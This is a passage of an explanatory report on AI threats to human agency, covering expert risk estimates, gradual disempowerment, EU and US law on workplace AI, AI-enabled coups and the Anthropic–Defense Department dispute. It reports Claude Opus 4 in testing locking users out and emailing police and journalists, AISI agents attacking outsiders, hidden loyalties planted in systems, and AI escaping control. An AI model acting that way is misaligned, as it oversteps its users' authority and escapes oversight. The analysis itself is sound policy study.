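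For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most limited restrictions |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant restrictions on thousands of people |
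| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Complete loss of rights, or violations across continents |

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the experts were to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. On this scale, Robodebt would count as a severe financial harm, because the Australian government refunded A$746 million after the scheme.

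The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
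| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Loss of human agency and autonomy was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, but the panel gave every risk a probability of at least 5%, even with mitigations. One expert's personal estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from loss of agency was 10%, or 5% with mitigations, on the grounds that cheap measures seldom address gradual changes that leave people with less power.

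Of the risks in the table, power centralisation and misalignment most closely match the two kinds of threat, and the panel rated them almost equally. The experts expected mitigations to reduce the probability for misalignment by nearly half, but the probability for power centralisation by less than 40%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it.

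### Why the figures cannot settle the question

These percentages are averages of the experts' estimates, and an average can hide disagreement. If two experts in ten put the probability at 70% and the other eight put it at 5%, the average would be 18%, which none of them estimated. The panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% confidence intervals for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) and dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlap, so even the order of the risks is uncertain.

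The experts were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do, and people who worry about a risk may be more likely to study it or answer a survey about it. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that the team was not saying these outcomes would definitely happen.

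The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. One expert observed that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also meet the definition, though the two would do very different damage to human agency.

The risks overlap, so adding up the percentages for institutional risks and comparing the total with system risks would count some disasters several times. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures, so its 21.5% can't be assigned to either kind of threat alone. Slattery called competitive dynamics a risk that "creates other risks". One expert imagined three large companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance,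 which would involve at least two of the study's categories.

### How people could lose control while every system works

In the usual account of loss of control, AI systems escape human direction. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another way for people to lose their influence. David Krueger, who objected to dividing risks into accidents and misuse, is one of the co-authors. Their argument does not need any AI system to rebel, deceive people or make a serious mistake. In outline, it goes like this:

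1. **Institutions need people.** Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create ideas and pass them on.
2. **This gives people power.** They can strike, buy from someone else, refuse an order or vote a government out. An institution that ignores them completely will eventually suffer for it.
3. **AI offers a substitute.** It becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more of this work, including the work of making decisions.
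4. **Competition spreads it.** A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and countries fear falling behind their rivals.
5. **People lose their leverage.** As institutions need them less, ignoring them costs less.
6. **The losses reinforce each other.** Companies that need fewer workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that needs fewer taxpayers has less reason to resist.
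7. **The change becomes hard to reverse.** By the time people object, strikes and boycotts may no longer have much effect.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and purchases. A general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue, and wages and purchases only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5%. The government can then afford to wait out the strike, even though strikes are still legal and all the software works perfectly.

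Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Either would be both an indirect threat on a very large scale and a structural risk.

Some Chinese police forces hired fewer staff after buying facial recognition. This is some evidence for one part of the argument, but it is far from showing that whole societies are losing their influence.

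### What counts as being in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people's ability to get what they want matters more than their ability to command a machine. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because they can't cook.

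They think control has four requirements:

- **Goals:** people must be able to choose their goals and change them later.
- **A working control loop:** they must be able to find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision.
- **Enough capacity:** they must have enough power, time and reach to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- **Alignment between the parts:** the departments, people or machines involved must not work against each other or against the overall goal.

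People can lose any of these without an AI system gaining control of anything. For example, a town might ask its residents whether to close a library and receive 50,000 AI-written letters from people who do not exist. The council could no longer find out what residents want, so the residents would lose some control over their town.

In this account, control is also relative to whose goals are at stake. Madison Square Garden's owner was in control when his staff removed Pinczewski, but Pinczewski was not. Calls for "human control" are ambiguous unless they specify whose goals they mean.

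The drawback of this definition is its breadth. A flood or a late train also stops people from reaching their goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long existed. They partly address this by distinguishing levels of control. Someone who can't choose her route around a warehouse has lost control at a low level, but she may still be able to change jobs, and if she can't, she may still be able to change the law as a citizen. Gradual disempowerment would be so serious because it could weaken control at all these levels at once.

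### Many small harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

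Accumulative risk differs from gradual disempowerment in two ways. It needs a final shock, whereas people could gradually lose their influence over institutions without any dramatic event. It can also combine system failures with institutional threats. For example, if a flaw in an AI system shuts down hospitals in a country whose citizens no longer believe official warnings, the flaw is the immediate cause of the damage, but years of lost trust make it much worse.

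A system failure that is minor in one society could be disastrous in another, which makes it harder to say which threat is larger. The theory that small harms can add up to a collapse is also hard to test, because almost any small harm could contribute, and nobody can show which ones did until a collapse happens.

### Would owners and voters still be in charge?

If AI systems do what people tell them to, somebody is still giving the instructions. Shareholders could tell their companies to look after people, and voters could elect a government that taxes AI profits and shares them out. Aligned systems might make this easier by warning people early that they are losing influence and by helping them organise.

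History gives this objection some support. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and remained one after oil made it less dependent on taxing ordinary work. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government's need for its citizens' labour falls.

But these examples are only partly reassuring. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway's government still needs people to run its schools, courts and army. Neither case shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody. Competition could also limit what owners can do for the public, because a company that spends its profits this way may lose out to one that buys more computers.

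The objection also applies more to owners than to everyone else. If a few thousand shareholders can still direct the machines, most people may have lost control to those shareholders, even though humanity has not lost it to AI. This could happen without the shareholders planning it, although a group could also use AI to seize power deliberately.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest where it assumes that AI will replace nearly all the work that gives people leverage. A small group can be powerful if its work is essential, as striking dockworkers have often shown. If people remain necessary for even a few such tasks, they may keep more influence than their share of the economy suggests, but that influence would belong mainly to the people who do those tasks.

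### More capable people, weaker publics?

AI can also increase what individuals can do. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work.

Most participants felt more capable. One repaired a door after a chatbot identified a part from a photograph. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge the specialists treating his son and said he no longer felt "out of control". People with the least stable lives, who often have the fewest other sources of help, reported the largest gains.

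Participants felt they had more agency, but Beacock and colleagues warn that this feeling may not last or lead to real power. The study included only daily users, so it would have missed people who tried a chatbot and gave up. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells such systems. Participants reported fewer gains in their ability to deal with large institutions than in other areas, and an actor in Germany felt powerless about AI's effect on society.

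AI can help people individually while leaving them worse off as a group. Some participants used chatbots to tailor job applications and get interviews. If every applicant does this, the number of jobs stays the same, and employers may use software to sort the extra applications. Applicants would then be better at writing to employers but have no more influence over them.

AI could also help people push back against institutions. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer might use it to challenge a landlord, and thousands of such groups could make institutions more responsive. No study has yet measured whether the gains to individuals outweigh the losses across a whole society. The evidence on both sides is mostly small studies, studies of single institutions, and theory.

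### Comparing the two threats

The table compares the threats as they stand today and at their worst.

| | Direct system failures | Indirect threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Small errors are common, but known attacks by agents are rare | Institutions use AI on people every day, though not always harmfully |
| **Severity today** | Usually limited to a task, a person or an organisation | Can cost hundreds of thousands of people money or opportunities |
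| **Severity at worst** | AI systems permanently escape human control | Most people permanently lose influence over institutions |
| **Reversibility** | Often good, unless the system can resist correction | Possible but slow, and harder as people lose leverage |
| **Ease of detection** | Often a visible error, unless the system hides it | The use may be public, but the harm can lack a clear beginning |

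On present evidence, indirect threats are larger today because they reach more people. The worst outcomes of each kind of threat are about equally bad for human agency, since in both, people can no longer change the decisions that govern their lives. Nobody can reliably say which is more likely, and expert estimates for misalignment and power centralisation are too close together and too uncertain to settle the question.

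Reversibility is a better reason to treat the two differently. Baude got his notes back and AISI stopped its agents, but Robodebt's refunds could not undo all that people went through while they believed they owed the money. For everyday harms, system failures are usually easier to reverse. This may change at the extreme. A highly capable system that resists correction might leave people no time to respond, while gradual disempowerment would probably leave them years to change course.

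People would have to notice in time that they were losing control, and no single event would make it obvious. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure human influence directly. For example, a government could publish the share of its revenue that comes from people's wages, or how often appeals change automated decisions. A steady fall in either figure would not prove that people were losing control, since tax reforms or better initial decisions could also cause it. But it would give voters a reason to ask questions while they could still influence the government.

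## Who has to prevent each kind of threat under the law?

Under European law, the builder of an AI system is responsible mainly for whether it works properly, and the institution that uses it is responsible for some of what happens to people as a result. A courier who loses her job over a wrong rating can rely on several rules, but she has fewer if the rating was accurate and the target was unreasonable, and most of those depend on whether the law treats her as an employee. American states have passed laws on powerful AI models and on employers' use of AI, but the laws on employers mostly deal with notice and discrimination.

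### Builders and users in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives separate duties to providers, which build or supply a system, and deployers, which use it. A company that builds its own system and uses it on its staff is both.

Article 5 bans some practices. Most of these bans have applied since February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. They cover some kinds of predictive policing, the indiscriminate collection of face images, and emotion recognition at work. They bind both providers and deployers, according to the law firm Freshfields. An employer cannot lawfully use software to detect unhappiness in its workers' voices, however accurate the software is. But the ban on emotion recognition applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so it does not cover software that judges the mood of written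 messages.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks them by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose, not by producing such material accidentally.

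Most of the Act's other duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include software that assigns tasks to workers, evaluates them or helps decide whether to dismiss them, as well as many systems for policing and public benefits.

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | Not supply or use certain systems | February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for sexual images |
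| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Proper use (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Appoint competent overseers, and tell workers before using the system on them | 2 December 2027 |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | Assess whose rights the system could harm before using it | 2 December 2027 |
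| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Providers | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | August 2025 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and policing. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement did not affect the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

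Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after 2027. If a private company is already using a system when the duties begin, the duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

*Article 26*, the European Commission's official text of deployers' duties, requires overseers to have both the training and the authority to do their job. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it.

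Of the duties in the law, the impact assessment in Article 27 comes closest to requiring an institution to consider whether it should use a system at all. The European Commission's *Recital 96* explains that private companies have to do one if they provide services of a public nature, such as education, health care or housing. A benefits office must consider in advance whom its software could harm. An ordinary employer, such as a delivery company with 50,000 couriers, does not have to.

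The duties for the most capable general-purpose models target direct system failures. A voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply, lists loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess. A developer can meet these duties and still sell its model to a company that uses it to monitor staff.

### What police and security services may still do

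The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, whoever uses them. An intelligence agency could use such a system to search old forum posts for opponents of a new law without having any duties under the Act, including those on oversight and notice. National and human rights law would still apply.

The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. Even for these purposes, police need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, according to the Council of the EU. London's watchlist, which police can use on an ordinary shopping street, would be hard to fit into these exceptions.

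The rules for searching recorded images are looser. From December 2027, police must request authorisation within 48 hours of such a search, unless it is an initial attempt to identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. The search that led police to Robert Dillon would probably have qualified for this exception. The European Commission's text also forbids police from making a harmful decision based solely on a match. Police could have argued that a witness had also picked Dillon out, although she was shown his photograph because of the match.

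The ban on live facial recognition covers only law enforcement, so a European arena that used it to keep out critics would not violate the ban. The arena would still be subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground before anyone uses a face scan to identify a person.

### A dismissed courier

Irena, a hypothetical courier, delivers food in Bratislava, Slovakia, through an app that classifies her as self-employed. The app rates her speed, and she loses her account if her rating falls too low. The law that helps her most is the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). It covers companies that organise work through an app or website and limits their automated systems, whether or not those systems use AI.

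Under Article 7, a platform may not use such systems to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives
- collect data while the worker is not working or offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union
- infer characteristics such as religion, health, migration status or political opinions
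- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database.

These limits apply however accurate the system is. They still allow the platform to time Irena's deliveries.

Suppose the app rated her too low because a faulty location signal made punctual deliveries look late. Only a person may decide to close her account, and the platform must give her written reasons. If she asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. The platform is responsible for the mistake even if another company wrote the software. From December 2027, that company may also have to answer to regulators if the software is a high-risk system and is not accurate enough.

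Now suppose every delivery time was correct, and Irena was slower than the target because she stopped at red lights and refused to ride on ice. A reviewer would find nothing in the record to correct, and the software's maker would have supplied what the platform ordered.

The directive forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. But this rule protects only workers in an employment relationship, so Irena must first settle whether she is really self-employed. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, the law presumes that she is an employee and the platform has to prove otherwise, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. An app that sets her pace and penalizes her for missing it is useful evidence of control.

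She would then have to show that the pressure was excessive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a call for governments to adopt the directive, cites a German study in which delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. Figures like these could support her case, though they do not show how many accidents the apps' targets caused.

| | Wrong rating | Accurate rating, unreasonable target |
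|---|---|---|
| **What the platform owes her** | A human decision, reasons, a review, and correction or compensation | The same procedure, plus protection from undue pressure if she is an employee |
| **What a separate software maker must answer for** | From December 2027, inaccuracy or poor design for oversight, unless the system is exempt | Usually nothing |
| **What she has to show** | That the record is wrong | That the pressure was excessive, once she counts as an employee |

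If the low ratings were accurate, her best hope may be the ordinary law on unfair dismissal, which varies between countries. The AI Act would require the platform to tell her about the system, but not to set a slower pace.

### Where the directive has become law

An EU directive generally gives workers enforceable rights against a private company only once their country has put it into national law. By the 2 December 2026 deadline for the platform work directive, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

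Human Rights Watch reports that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. A courier in Berlin can therefore rely only on older law. According to the European Commission, the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and, where it allows them, usually gives people a right to human intervention. The regulation could help her with a wrong rating, but it does not regulate the target.

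Some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, which employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the new law adopting the directive to reduce protections for other workers, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Czech labour ministry did not respond to a request for comment before the article was published.

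The Commission can take governments to court for adopting directives late, but the resulting fines do not restore a courier's lost account. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers.

Couriers and drivers have won cases under the GDPR. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, with little more than symbolic involvement from its staff. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian branch of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Both cases concerned systems that a company used on its workers, and neither required proof that the software had malfunctioned.

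### The same courier in the United States

American states have addressed system failures most directly in laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including by escaping its developer's or user's control. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

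In *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that California's developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but that these reports are not public. If an AI agent attacked someone's software project, that person could not look up whether the same model had done this before.

None of this would help Irena if she delivered food in Chicago. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. A rating that is equally wrong for everyone, or a target that is equally harsh, does not break the rule against discrimination. The law also might not cover Irena, because she is self-employed. Seattle offers more protection. An ordinance in effect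 there since January 2025 limits the reasons for which app companies may deactivate workers and gives workers a way to challenge the decision.

Rules on biometric surveillance also vary by place. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get written consent before collecting face scans, and people can sue companies that don't. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. The law exempts government agencies, so it does not restrict police searches. In New York City, businesses such as Madison Square Garden must post a sign if they collect biometric data, and they may not sell it. These rules would not have stopped the Garden from keeping Benjamin Pinczewski out of the hockey game.

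### What large companies say about human agency

Companies could do more than the law requires, but few publicly mention this risk. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They looked for any statement that recognised one of 24 AI risks, whether or not the company described a response.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
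|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Power centralisation | 0% |

All four companies that mentioned loss of human agency were in the information sector. IBM warned that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically and make choices. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, argued that AI should assist human decisions and not replace them. Salesforce was concerned that its AI might send emails that a sales manager had not approved.

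These statements mostly concern people who use AI or work alongside it, such as the sales manager whom Salesforce wants to keep in control. The published extracts do not mention workers rated by software or members of the public watched by it.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk it was for, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, most of them do to protect human agency. The 272 experts surveyed by the same research group rated deployers' responsibility for this risk at an average of 4.2 out of 5. Only 4% of the deployers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged it.

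A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish good principles and ignore them. Saeri and colleagues studied only publicly traded companies, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. They emailed most of the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

One proposal is for large companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, with additions for their industry and their role in AI. There is some evidence that compulsory reporting can change behaviour. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Human agency is harder to measure than emissions, but a platform could start by publishing how many accounts it closed and how many it restored after a review.

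### Uses that fall between the duties

The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging, and would probably exclude Australia's home care tool if that tool follows fixed rules, as the health department insists. The GDPR can still apply to such programs in Europe, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not.

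Warehouse workers also have a gap in their legal protection. Ana, the invented picker whose scanner timed her work, has an ordinary employer, so the Platform Work Directive doesn't cover her. If her scanner's software counts as high-risk AI, her employer will have to tell her about it from December 2027, unless the software was already in use by then and its design stays much the same. General laws on health and safety, data protection and dismissal also apply, but the AI Act doesn't limit how fast her employer may make her work using an accurate scanner.

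The AI Act largely exempts research and testing until a provider puts a model or system on the market or into use (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a test can reach the real world by mistake, as happened when AISI's agents attacked outsiders.

EU rules can also fail to cover harm caused by ordinary assistants. A program that renumbers pages is not high-risk, so it does not have to be designed for oversight. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation when defective software destroys their data, but not if they used the data for professional purposes. A professor in Paris whose lecture notes were destroyed this way would have to rely on her contract with the provider or on national law.

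The widest gap in the law is for harms that no single company causes, such as gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone breaking a rule. The AI Act requires some deployers to assess how their own system affects people's rights, but none of them has to assess the combined effect of everyone's systems.

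## Can protection against one threat make the other worse?

Protection against either threat can make the other worse. An AI system that reliably obeys the institution using it is less likely to do something nobody wanted, but it will also carry out orders that an official or employee might have refused. People who fear dangerous AI also propose to scan users' conversations, check their identities and control which models companies may release, and each of these measures gives somebody more power over the public.

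### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a minister wants a list of everyone who attended a lawful rally, and compiling it takes 40 clerks. If each clerk independently has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Software that lets four clerks do the work cuts that chance to 19%, and software that needs no clerks cuts it to zero, unless the software itself can refuse. With real clerks the chance could be higher or lower, because they influence each other. One resignation may lead others to resign, and one arrest may scare the rest into complying.

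People who refuse orders have sometimes helped stop a seizure of power. In August 1991, a coup by hard-line Soviet officials collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. But an official who refuses on grounds of conscience can also deny people their rights. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, and the couples who applied to her would have been better off if a machine had handled their applications.

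### Coups that need few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could make refusals like those of 1991 irrelevant. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and technicians. If AI systems could do that work, a few people at the top of a government or an AI company might not need anyone else's cooperation. (Gradual disempowerment could weaken people's leverage in a similar way without any plot.)

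The plotters could proceed in several ways. A leader could openly commission systems that answer to him personally, such as military drones that obey even the president's illegal orders. Someone who helps build a system could hide a loyalty in it and exploit that loyalty once the army depends on the system. Or a small group could keep to itself a model that is far better at planning, hacking and designing weapons than anything its opponents have.

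All of this assumes that AI could replace people who carry weapons as well as people who write reports. It also assumes that the group would have a big enough lead that defenders with their own AI could not stop it, and that courts, rivals and the rest of the army would respond too late. The group would also need systems that reliably do what it wants. Such reliability can't be taken for granted after AISI's test in July, but much alignment research aims to achieve it.

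One commenter in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* thinks that an attempted coup by humans would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust AI with the job, and they could not easily use people to keep it under control. The commenter accepts that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment works, because the AI systems would have handed power to the person who asked for it.

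### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not directly see how the department used the model.

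In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough, a worry about system failure. On surveillance, it worried partly that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of such records into accounts of individual lives. Better engineering would answer the worries about reliability, but it would make Claude even more useful for lawful mass surveillance.

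The department held that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should limit the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. One official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had expected the department to phone for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, the broadcaster DW reported. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses.

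This argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can stop a government from spying on voters might also stop it from doing something those voters chose. But the government has a lot of influence over what counts as lawful, and people whose records it buys have no say in the contract.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called these threats contradictory because they implied that the same product was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3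 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be a risk under the law** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
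| **Need for a bad motive** | Yes | No |
| **Free speech** | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because of the contract dispute |
| **Result** | Against the government | For the government, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. She left the department free to choose another supplier. The appeals judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but held that the other law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

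A D.C. Circuit majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulating the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). If the ruling stands, a developer that builds a refusal into its model gives the government a possible reason to exclude it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that officials could use the law against any contractor whose restrictions they dislike, even if those restrictions are lawful and applied in good faith. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the decision could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

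On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work. The Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

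### A stronger promise or a better view

Hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, Hegseth and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an agreement in principle, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, but it keeps its models on its own cloud servers and runs the safety software itself, including programs that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that this lets it verify independently that the department respects its limits.

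Anthropic therefore had the firmer prohibition, while OpenAI has the better means of noticing a violation. OpenAI's contract prohibits unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, but critics point out in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the contract refers to laws and department policies that could change. It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's software blocks something lawful. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who says this depends on contract language about which provision prevails.

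Both arrangements leave the public relying on a company's goodwill. That is better than no protection, but Philip Pettit would not call it freedom.

### Models that refuse and models that report

A model that refuses could replace some of the protection that the 40 clerks provided. Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its model Claude should behave. Illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier or an official might. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI also rules out the use of its models for mass surveillance. But Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so an agency may get a different model from the one described to the public.

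Reporting someone is a bigger step than refusing to help them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how the model would act when given evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools and an instruction to act boldly. It sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police.

Maya, a hypothetical nurse, works for a care company whose AI assistant can read all staff messages. If the company tells the assistant to report anyone who mentions a union, and it reports her, the system has worked as instructed and the threat comes from her employer. If nobody asked for reports, but the assistant wrongly reports her to the police for stealing medicine, the harm comes from the system. She may lose her job in both cases, but the first calls for a law that limits what employers may monitor, while the second requires the developer to change the model.

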